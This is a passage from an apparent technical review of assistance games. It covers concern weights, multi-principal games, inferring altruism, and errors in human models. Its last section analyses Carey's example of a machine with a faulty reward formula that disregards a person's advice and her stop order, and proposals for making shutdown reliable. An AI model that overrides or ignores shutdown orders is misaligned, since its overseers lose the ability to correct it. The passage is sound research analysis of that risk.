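This could happen quickly. Suppose a learner values its own meal at 1 and starts by valuing Ahmed's at 0.5. Each time it watches Ahmed eat and receives no reward, it corrects a fifth of the error. After ten of Ahmed's meals, it values his meal at 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.05.

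Byrnes thinks that people simulate one another by default. He calls this "empathetic simulation" and says that it can accompany any motive, including a torturer's. When a commenter objected that simulating an unpleasant state is itself unpleasant, he answered that people can draw an analogy and still notice where it fails. Someone who doesn't care about Ahmed may see him being punched, briefly imagine being punched, and then realise that he himself won't be hurt. Another commenter had similarly noticed that imagining an opponent's dismay at a sudden comeback in a strategy game made him chuckle.

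A different objection is that children depend on the people around them, so they could learn to value those people's well-being because it predicts their own. Byrnes doubts that this concern would last into adulthood, since people drop many childhood habits as soon as their circumstances change. He concludes that lasting concern needs a specific evolved mechanism, which may use the overlap between representations of oneself and others.

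His argument fits Batson's results if humans have such a mechanism and the instructions trigger it. He reasons about how learning ought to work and offers no experiment. Still, his argument gives the designer of an assistance game a reason to write concern into the payoff instead of waiting for it to emerge from a better model of people.

### An adjustable concern weight

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents in which a designer can change concern for a partner without changing understanding of the partner. They used active inference, a framework in which an agent acts to minimise expected free energy. In their experiments, this amounts to maximising (1 − λ) times the agent's own expected payoff plus λ times its partner's, where λ is the concern weight. Agents that learn about their partner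 also get a bonus for actions likely to reveal how much the partner cares about others. λ stays fixed throughout.

The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

The researchers compared three agents. The self-interested one has λ = 0 and a simple fixed method of predicting its partner. The second also has λ = 0 but learns about its partner from experience, updating its beliefs about how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and concerned the partner is. The empathic agent learns in the same way and has λ = 0.6. Each pair played 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 25 runs:

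| Pair | Share of rounds in which both cooperate | Share in which both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Two agents that only learn about each other | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Two empathic agents | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Agents that learned about their partner but had no concern for it did not cooperate. The payoffs nearly guarantee this result, because these agents look only one round ahead. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so no prediction could give an agent with λ = 0 a reason to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design with a separate predictive model and concern weight should behave similarly, and they cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a related case. The experiment shows that prediction and concern can be separate settings in an agent, but it gives no evidence that they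 would stay separate in a system not designed that way.

Understanding affects behaviour when concern is near the level at which cooperation begins. With a partner at λ = 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% for an agent at λ = 0.4, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% for one at λ = 0.2.

Foresight can have a much larger effect. The researchers paired an agent at λ = 0.3 with a partner playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The agent cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95% when it looked two rounds ahead, and its own average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Its concern for the partner had not changed, but an observer who judged concern by cooperation would have thought it had.

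Behaviour can also fail to reveal ill will. Pairs of agents that valued each other's losses both defected in every round, and purely self-interested pairs did so in 99.9% of rounds.

### The cost of fixed concern

When an empathic agent met either of the agents with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it scored 4.99 points a round less than its partner. If it had defected too, it would have earned 1 point a round instead of almost nothing, and its partner would have earned about 4 points a round less.

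Predicting the partner better does not protect it. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, the advantage of cooperating over defecting, by the agent's own objective, is

5λ − 1 − p.

If the agent is certain that its partner will defect (p = 0), cooperation is worthwhile whenever λ is above 0.2. If it is certain that its partner will cooperate, λ has to be above 0.4, because by cooperating the agent loses 2 points and the partner gains only 3. An agent with λ = 0.6 therefore has more reason to cooperate as it becomes surer that its partner will defect. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, an empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated.

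Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how the partner behaves, though they haven't tried it. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already built an agent whose concern varies with the situation. It infers another agent's reward by inverse reinforcement learning and combines it with its own. In the notation used here, its concern weight is

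λ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · ρ)).

ρ lies between −1 and 1 and compares how well off the other agent and the agent itself would be after an action. It is positive when the other would be better off. The designer chooses c, which sets how sharply the agent's concern, λ, responds to ρ. With c = 3, λ is about 0.95 when the other would be much worse off, 0.5 when the two would be equally well off, and 0.05 when the other would be much better off. The agent can therefore help others without, for example, letting a predator eat it.

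But in this design, understanding and caring are not independent. The agent calculates ρ from what it has inferred about the other's reward, so if it mistakenly thinks the other is doing well, it also cares less. An assistance game avoids this by keeping λ fixed.

### One person and everybody else

With λ = 1 towards one person, the machine in an assistance game has nothing of its own to lose, so a selfish person can't exploit it the way defectors exploited the empathic agent. Other people may be harmed instead.

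Suppose the person it serves puts weight λᴴ on her neighbour's good and 1 − λᴴ on her own. The machine is considering an act that would gain her 10 and cost the neighbour 30. It values the act at

10(1 − λᴴ) − 30λᴴ = 10 − 40λᴴ,

so it goes ahead if λᴴ is below one quarter. For a person with λᴴ = 0.1, the act is worth 6, even though it does three times as much harm as good. A machine that shares her reward completely also shares her indifference to other people.

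The obvious remedy is to have the machine serve everyone its actions affect. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people, called its principals, and maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of whoever is worst off. Each person still wants the best outcome for themselves, so the person and the robot no longer have the common interest that made teaching worthwhile in the original game.

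The office-supply game shows what can go wrong. Alice has θ = 0.7 and Bob has θ = 0.2, so Alice prefers paperclips and Bob prefers staples. The machine asks each of them for their θ, believes the answers, and maximises the sum of their rewards:

| What they tell the machine | The machine makes | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| Bob says his θ is 0 | 90 staples | 27 | 72 |
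| Bob says 0 and Alice says 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |

Bob gains 22 by exaggerating, and Alice can undo the damage only by exaggerating too. Once both have done so, neither gains by going back to the truth. They get the same outcome as if both had been honest, but the machine's estimates of what they want are now wrong.

Fickinger and colleagues use results from voting theory to show how general the problem is. They consider people who demonstrate what they want and care much more about what the robot does afterwards than about the demonstration. Ideally, each person would have a strategy that was best whatever the others did. The only deterministic procedures that guarantee this either restrict the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person decide.

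Another experiment, in a small grid world, tested whether a person could benefit from deceiving a robot that applied inverse reinforcement learning to the combined demonstrations of two people. The second person did best by taking the path they really preferred when the two wanted similar things, but did better by taking a misleading path when the first person's goals were very different.

Even honest people's choices can give the machine too little information. Suppose two people choose option A and one chooses option B. The first two may love A, or they may barely prefer it while the third desperately wants B. If all three always pick their favourite, the machine sees the same choices in both cases and can't tell which option has the larger total value. Fickinger and colleagues prove that for some sets of preferences, a machine that watches perfectly rational people for a while and then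 commits to one option falls further and further behind the best option over time. With one perfectly rational person, the machine learns the best option and avoids this loss.

People have less reason to deceive the robot when their demonstrations have consequences for them. Someone who has to live with a bad option for many rounds to mislead the robot may lose more than they gain. The researchers prove that with enough such rounds, a strategy that is dishonest too often is always worse than an honest one. This protection is weaker when people act out their choice only once. With three people, three options and a majority-style vote, one ninth of the possible combinations of preferences can be manipulated if people announce their choices but not if they act them out.

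A machine that divides its concern among several people can give each of them a reason to mislead it. Concern therefore affects understanding in these games, even though the designer specifies the two separately.

### Telling wants from altruism

A machine that serves several people also needs information about how much they care about one another. Suppose Alice gives Bob's good the same weight as her own, while Bob cares only about himself. If the machine adds up what each of them is trying to achieve, it gives Bob's own wants a weight of one and a half and Alice's a weight of one half. Because she is generous, her own wants count a third as much as his. To treat them equally, the machine would have to separate what Alice wants for herself from what she wants for Bob.

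Alice's behaviour may not reveal the difference. Suppose she again has θ = 0.7 and shares an office with a colleague whose θ is 0.1. If she weights her own reward and her colleague's equally, she acts as if a paperclip were worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. A selfish woman with θ = 0.4 would act the same way. If the colleague then left, a machine that had mistaken Alice for the selfish woman would make 90 staples, worth 27 to Alice, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 63.

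Watching her with another colleague can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose this colleague has θ = 0.9. Alice acts as if a paperclip were worth 0.8, while the selfish woman still acts as if it were worth 0.4. The colleagues' values differ by 0.8 and Alice's apparent value rose by 0.4, so her concern weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Her own θ must then be 0.7.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general version of this result. They model each person's total reward as their own reward plus w times the average reward of the others in the group. In a pair, w = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and a negative w means wanting the other to do badly. If an observer sees every person in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can recover each person's w exactly and each person's own reward up to a constant.

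The theorem assumes that people respond to one another noisily rationally, know one another's rewards, and care equally about everyone they meet. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the assumption about rationality has to come from outside the data. The assumption of equal concern is also doubtful for humans, since the readers cared more about a puppy than about a student. If Alice gave her first colleague a weight of one half and her second colleague none, the method in the office example would wrongly estimate both her concern weight, at 0.375 for each colleague, and her own θ, at 0.58.

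In simulations that met the assumptions, observing agents in several groups made estimates of their altruism much more accurate. Villin and Dimitrakakis generated random three-player games and scaled the errors so that random guessing would score 1. Their best method had an error of 0.024 with data from different combinations of four agents, and 0.352 with data from only one combination.

They then simulated a kitchen in which three chefs worked in pairs. One chef wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver dishes, and one wanted both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with w between −0.25 and 0, and might block a colleague's way to the cooking pot. An AI watched them, then replaced one member of a pair and tried to act with whatever level of altruism the researchers chose. When it had seen all three pairs, its effect on the remaining chef was close to that of a partner who knew the chefs'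 true rewards. The error was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when it had seen only one pair.

An existing method that saw only one pair had an error of 0.450. As the researchers raised its intended altruism, the chef working with it did no better and sometimes worse. The concern weight multiplies the machine's inferred reward, so if the machine has mistaken a chef's hostility for something the chef wants, a higher weight makes it act more strongly on that mistake.

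## Which errors in the model of the person turn help into harm

Some of a machine's mistakes about a person come from the human model, which can lead it to misinterpret what she does. Others come from Θ or the reward formula. If these leave out something she values, the machine can't take it into account, however well it interprets her behavior.

Many of these errors do little damage, but a few leave the person worse off than if the machine had ignored her behaviour or had done what she told it. More data corrects some errors but makes the machine more confident in others.

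### The wrong level of rationality

A designer who uses the noisily rational model must choose a value for β but rarely knows the right one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a game where a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to obey. Each action has a list of features φ(a), and its value to the person is θ · φ(a), where θ gives each feature a weight. The person is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. The robot can obey every order, or it can infer θ from all the orders so far and take the action with the highest estimated value.

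Milli and colleagues measured how much more reward the robot brings the person by acting on its estimate of what they want than by obeying. If this gain is negative, the person would have been better off with a robot that just followed orders. If the robot's model is correct, acting on the mean of its belief never does worse on average than obeying, and it does better whenever the person is less than perfectly rational. The gain is eventually larger for less rational people, because they give more bad orders for the robot to override, but it takes longer to appear because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

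A wrong β need not cause any loss. Milli and colleagues proved that it makes no difference to a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed orders most probable. In the noisily rational formula, β and θ appear only as a product. If the estimate under the true β is θ̂, the estimate under a wrong value β′ is

θ̂′ = (β / β′) · θ̂.

This multiplies every weight by the same positive number, so the robot ranks the actions as before.

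A Bayes-optimal robot, which acts on the mean of its belief, has no such guarantee, because β also determines how far an observation moves that belief from the prior. Suppose the robot in the office-supply game starts with a uniform belief and sees the person make two staples. If it assumes β = 1, it makes 90 staples. If it assumes β = 0.2, it learns too little from the observation and makes 50 of each.

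The result for maximum likelihood also depends on Θ, which has to contain every rescaled version of each reward. The office-supply game doesn't meet this condition, because the values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1. Suppose a woman has θ = 0.25 and chooses with β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 5. She often makes something other than two staples, and the robot takes this as a sign that she hardly minds which she gets. However long it watches, its estimate settles at

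1/2 − (β / β′) · (1/2 − θ) = 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45.

At that value, 90 staples appear to be worth 49.5, so the robot makes 50 staples and 50 paperclips. She gets a value of 50 when she could have had 67.5, but the mistake can't make the robot infer that she prefers paperclips.

The theorem doesn't cover the navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the robot did best with an intermediate β. That experiment limited the size of the weights, and the simulated person was teaching the robot instead of making noisily rational choices. The best β was therefore the one that made her lessons clearest, not an estimate of how many mistakes she made.

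Getting the *kind* of irrationality wrong does more damage than getting the amount wrong. *Human irrationality* compared robots that knew a simulated person's bias with robots that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption hurt the robot's inferences far more than which bias the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person sees only the nearer of two rewards and walks towards it. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the farther reward can't be much larger, although the person never took it into account.

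### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that had the wrong list of features, some with too few and others with too many. Each step offered 10 possible actions, and 10 features mattered to the person. The researchers drew the weights and the features at random.

Robots with extra features still did better than robots that obeyed every order. They eventually did as well as a robot with the right features, because they could learn to give the irrelevant ones a weight of zero. Robots with missing features sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. They also obeyed too rarely, whereas robots with extra features obeyed more often than a robot with the right features. This is probably because extra features give a robot more ways to explain an order as a sensible choice, while a robot with too few features treats an order it can't explain as a mistake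 and overrides it.

Suppose a robot can make 0, 20 or 100 staples, and the only feature it knows is the number of staples. A positive weight on staples makes 100 the best choice, and a negative weight makes 0 the best. No weight makes 20 the single best choice. If a woman with a small cupboard orders 20 staples, a robot that acts on its estimate will make 100 or none, and repeating the order won't help.

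But her order also shows that something is missing from the robot's list, and Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. They proved that a maximum-likelihood robot always obeys the first order it receives if some θ would make that order the best choice and the robot considers large enough weights. With only one order as evidence, the θ that fits best is one under which the order was right. So if the robot would disobey a first order, none of the rewards it considers makes that order the best choice.

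The test works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds, which was ten in the simulations.
2. For each of those orders, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed.
3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its estimate from the whole history. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

In the simulations, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

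The test assumes that a person with no hidden concerns will rarely give an order that no θ can explain, but a careless person might do so often. It also misses omissions when each order still fits some θ. For example, if the woman's cupboard is full and she orders no staples, the robot concludes that she dislikes them. The test can't detect a wrong human model either, since someone who makes paperclips from habit behaves just like someone who wants paperclips. Finally, it relies on a property of the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple test for a Bayes-optimal robot.

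### Options the person never had

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only relative to the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping, though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

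In the office-supply game, the same error can make the robot infer the opposite of what a person prefers. A woman with θ = 0.2 prefers staples but has run out of material for them, so she can make two paperclips or nothing. She makes the paperclips, which are worth 0.4 to her. A robot that knew her options would learn nothing about θ from this choice and would make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. But if it thinks she could have made staples and doesn't know that she could have made nothing, it concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 18 to her. This can happen even when the robot's model of how she chooses is accurate and its only mistake is about her options.

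Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error in simulated grids that contained a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to her, and the robot inferred her reward using a different set of routes. The researchers then measured regret, the reward that the robot lost compared with one that knew her real options. They ran 24 cases for each version:

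| The robot's mistake about her options | Whether she had the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooks some | Yes | 0.04 |
| It adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| It overlooks some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| It adds some | No, the robot only assumed she did | 0.23 |
| It overlooks some and adds others | No, the robot only assumed she did | 2.06 |

In every row the median regret was zero, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In these disasters, all the routes open to the person are long and cross lava, and she takes the least bad one. The robot overlooks the worse routes and assumes she had better ones. Her choice then looks like the worst available, so the robot concludes that she wants long routes and lava.

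A proof by Freedman and colleagues explains the near-zero averages at the top of the table. Average regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from her real options as from the assumed ones, and if the two sets are equally likely to occur with their roles swapped. Each loss then has a matching gain. A designer whose mistakes lean in one direction doesn't meet the second condition. Robots that overlooked options tended to become overconfident, while those that only added options tended to be underconfident.

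Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the disastrous cases rarer. But extra options can also lead the robot astray. In the peanut example, it goes wrong because it counts an option that the shopper never considered. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end. The robot also counted a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and this one extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

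A robot can detect that it is wrong about a person's options when she does something it thought impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default. But it can't detect the error this way if she chooses something it thought she could do.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach the robot, so the robot has to judge whether an act was meant to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake teaching for ordinary behaviour or ordinary behaviour for teaching.

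In their example, a person shows a robot a route. The pavement is always allowed, but the grass may not be. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses both surfaces equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. If it expects ordinary behaviour, it now puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 1/3, but if it expects a lesson, it is certain that the grass isn't allowed.

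To put numbers on the consequences, suppose that crossing the grass later is worth 4 if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't. The robot that expects ordinary behaviour will cross in either case, because even at a probability of 1/3 the expected value is 2/3. The robot that expects a lesson will cross only if it has seen the person do so. The average results are:

| | Person is just walking | Person is teaching |
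|---|---|---|
| Robot expects ordinary behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot expects a lesson | 1 | 2 |

The robot that expects a lesson does best if it is right and worst if it is wrong. Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds, with ties possible, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ be the person's ordinary behaviour and R₀ the robot's best response to it. Let H₁ be teaching behaviour that does at least as well as H₀ when paired with R₀, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. Then

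U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first step holds because R₁ is the best response to teaching, the second because teaching improves on ordinary behaviour, and the third because R₀ is the best response to ordinary behaviour. The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, or even rationally, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment with sixty people, who moved through small grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants tried to score points. The rest knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

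As the theorem predicts, robots made worse inferences when they read ordinary behaviour as a lesson than when they read lessons as ordinary behaviour. But the robot that expected lessons did no better even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan attribute this to variation in how much people teach, which they say reduces that robot's accuracy more than the other's. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference.

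They also found that a human model can become better at predicting what people do while the robot becomes worse at inferring what they want, so predictive accuracy is not enough to judge a human model fitted to data. The experiment is also in tension with the more recent claim by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac that treating acts as deliberate signals helps no matter how accurately the machine models the person. At the least, the benefit seems to depend on the task and on how the robot represents teaching.

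### When a small error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in a human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, and gives conditions under which this can't happen. This matters to designers because every human model is slightly wrong.

They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D. It is zero when the model matches the person, and it grows as the model gives lower probability to things she actually does. Their negative result concerns problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. Take any assumed model, any set of observed acts and any ε > 0. There is then a possible person who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation and for every θ, and for whom each observed act was the most likely one, yet

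‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ · (the largest squared distance between any two values in Θ).

θ̃ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and θ\* is the true value. The proof constructs a person who follows the model almost everywhere. However, if her reward is θ\*, she strongly favours a tiny range of acts around each act the robot observed. These ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect D, but all the robot's evidence comes from them.

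Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since her quirks would have to coincide with the data. Their positive result rules her out with two assumptions. First, a single θ must fit the data best. Second, the logarithm of the probability of each act, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c, both for the person and for the model. This property is called strong log-concavity. On average over the data that the person might produce, it then follows that

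E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(person ‖ model)],

where the right-hand side averages over the situations that the person actually encounters. Since the left-hand side is a squared distance, a model with a quarter of the divergence halves the limit on the typical distance.

Log-concavity roughly means that once an act becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. Some simple problems violate this, such as a three-by-three grid described by Hong and colleagues in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

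They also derived limits for particular biases. If the person discounts future rewards by γ\* and the model assumes γ̃, then

E[D] ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. So a smaller error in the discount rate lowers the limit, but the limit can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed rate of 0.98 and a true rate of 0.97, it is 500, which is too large to tell a designer anything useful.

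In experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over where they moved, or who were still learning the task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The robot had to infer where the pad was, and its estimates steadily improved as the researchers blended the model of an expert pilot with a model fitted to the real players.

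This is encouraging evidence that better human models lead to better help, though the robot had to learn only one number in each task. The researchers also varied the model only along a single path from expert to human, so they did not search for small errors that do large damage.

### Which errors inference can tolerate

Some errors remain however much behaviour the machine observes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which differences between the person and the model would still let a machine with unlimited data infer the person's reward well enough, by two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

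A machine that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error under either standard. Under the stronger standard, a machine that assumes noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β, so the person must really be noisily rational. It meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every possible act at least occasionally and, in each situation, takes the best acts most often. For any other way of behaving, there is some reward that the machine would get wrong.

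This condition is easier to check against real behaviour than log-concavity. Someone who makes many random slips can satisfy it, but the woman who makes paperclips from habit does not, because the act she performs most often isn't the best one for her. A designer should therefore worry more about a consistent bias than about a lot of noise.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the environment where the machine observed the person. The office-supply robot's options differ from the person's, so with the wrong β it can rank her options correctly and still choose badly among its own.

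The models also require the machine to know how the person discounts the future and how her environment works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that nearly correct assumptions about these don't guarantee nearly correct rewards, contrary to their initial expectation. They used a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if the rankings are almost unrelated. They proved that if the discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The theorem covers optimal and noisily rational models, in any environment where actions make some difference to what happens next.

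The argument uses pairs of rewards that produce identical behaviour. Imagine that a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop at a town on the way. Start with any reward, then add 950 for reaching the town and subtract 1,000 for going on from there. If she discounts the next step by 0.95, the changes cancel:

950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0.

She behaves the same under both rewards, but at a discount of 0.96 the changes add up to 950 − 960 = −10, which may be enough to reverse the decision to stop. A machine that wrongly assumes 0.96 infers the same reward from her behaviour in both cases, and judged at that discount, the inferred reward can't be close to both of the true ones. Larger numbers can make the gap arbitrarily wide.

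An error about how the environment works has a similar effect. Suppose an act leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Someone who values each outcome at 1 behaves like someone who values A at 101 and B at −99, because the act is worth 1 to both. If the probability of A is really 60%, the act is worth 1 to the first person and 21 to the second. Skalse and Abate proved that if these probabilities are wrong for even one act in one situation, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

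A third theorem covers small behavioural errors of any kind. If the human model is continuous, so that slightly different rewards lead to slightly different behaviour, then no limit on the behavioural error can guarantee a distance below 1. The theorem applies whenever the machine considers all rewards of some fixed size. It holds mainly because people with weak but opposite preferences behave almost alike. With β = 1, someone with θ = 0.49 makes two staples 34.0% of the time, and someone with θ = 0.51 does so 32.7% of the time. They rank staples and paperclips in opposite orders, so confusing them is a complete reversal as measured by the distance. But if the machine had to choose between making 90 staples and making 90 paperclips, the mistake would reduce either person's reward by only 1.8.

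That explains part of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who measured the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large between two rewards that rank everything identically and small between two that rank everything in opposite ways. They add that in most real cases several rewards fit the data equally well, which violates the assumption of a single best θ. But their own results describe the worst case, where one strange pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee, and few real travellers would gain 950 by reaching a town and lose 1,000 by leaving it. Together, the two lines of work suggest that moderate errors often do moderate damage, but that a designer can't prove this in advance for a particular person.

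A designer could exclude the strange rewards from Θ. Skalse and Abate note that this may restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward stays in the set. But it conflicts with the lesson from missing features, which was to include too much rather than too little. Narrowing Θ protects the machine from some errors in the human model, but makes it more likely to leave out something the person cares about.

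The table lists the errors. "Reading" marks errors that distort what the machine infers from the person's behaviour, and "range" marks those that limit what the machine can care about.

| Error | What it corrupts | Result | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Reading | Often harmless; can make the machine too cautious or too bold | Yes if Θ allows rewards of any scale, otherwise no |
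| Unmodelled habit or bias | Reading | Can make the machine confident in the wrong preference | Not more of the same behaviour, but other evidence may |
| Missing features | Range | Can be worse than plain obedience | No, though some orders reveal that a feature is missing |
| Surplus features | Neither | Still better than obedience | Yes |
| Wrong set of options | Reading | Usually small; occasionally the opposite of what she wants | Only if her real options change or she does something unexpected |
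| Lesson read as ordinary behaviour | Reading | Conclusions too weak | Usually |
| Ordinary behaviour read as a lesson | Reading | Conclusions too strong | Only if the machine has not ruled out the truth |
| Wrong discount rate or dynamics | Reading | No guarantee, even for a tiny error | No |

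## Whether the assistant can be corrected when its model is wrong

Some errors in a machine's model of a person don't show in her behaviour, so the machine can't find them by watching her more closely. But she may notice them when she sees what it is about to do, and tell it to stop. Defenders of assistance games argue that a machine unsure of what she wants will treat her order as evidence of what she wants and comply, which gives her a chance to correct its mistakes.

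Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends this view with a story about his dog. The dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. A machine may likewise prefer to keep running until somebody objects and then prefer to stop, because the objection is evidence that continuing would end badly. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects a machine to resist must assume it is badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it. An assistance game is designed to rule out indifference, but the machine can still be confused about what people want.

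### An error of sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested the argument on a machine whose programmers have made a mistake in its reward formula. In his game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth

2 − 52θ,

which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Before it chooses, the person recommends an act, and the machine assumes that her recommendations are right more than 99% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have written a plus sign instead of the minus. The machine doesn't consider this possibility.

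With the right formula, the machine follows her advice. With the wrong one, it calculates that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever she recommends:

| Formula | θ | Probability | The machine's act | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.45 | Risky, as she advised | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 0.45 | Safe, as she advised | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.05 | Risky, as she advised | 2 |
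| Wrong | 1 | 0.05 | Risky, against her advice | −50 |

The last row contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she can't make up the loss, and her best possible average is −1.05.

Carey then added an off switch. Once the machine has started the risky act, the person can order it to stop, which is worth 0. This changes nothing, because the faulty machine's formula values continuing at 2 or 54, depending on θ. Stopping is worse in both cases, so the machine treats the order as a mistake. Such a mistake is equally likely for either value of θ, so the machine learns nothing about θ from the order. It continues, and the person loses 50.

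The off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't help a person whose machine has a faulty model, because it gives the machine a reason to wait only if the machine assigns some probability to harm, and the faulty one assigns none. Carey points out that the deference theorems assume a correct belief about θ given the evidence. A machine with the wrong formula or prior may never reach such a belief, however many orders it receives. The office-supply robot could fail in the same way if a woman with a full cupboard ordered it to stop, since no value of θ would explain the order.

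A defender can answer that the machine was too sure of its formula and that a better design would make it doubt the formula too. Suppose the faulty machine allowed a 10% chance that its sign was wrong and expected the person to get the stop order wrong 1% of the time. Before hearing the order, it would estimate a 5% chance that carrying on would leave her 50 worse off. The order would raise this to about 84%. Carrying on would then have an expected value of about −38, so the machine would stop.

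This works because the designer foresaw the error. Carey replies that a machine correctable in this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which can contain errors too. A faulty machine may also show no sign of its fault beforehand. Carey imagines one that treats a good act and a bad act as the same. It would predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the test for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed, and then perform the bad act every time.

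His alternative is a fixed rule that the machine stops whenever the person orders it to, without calculating whether it should. She can then recommend the safe act and order the machine to stop if it starts on the risky one. A machine with the right formula yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If she also recommends the risky act whenever θ is 0, and lets the machine finish it, the expected value rises to 1.45, which is 2.5 more than she could get without the rule.

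### When the machine has nothing left to learn

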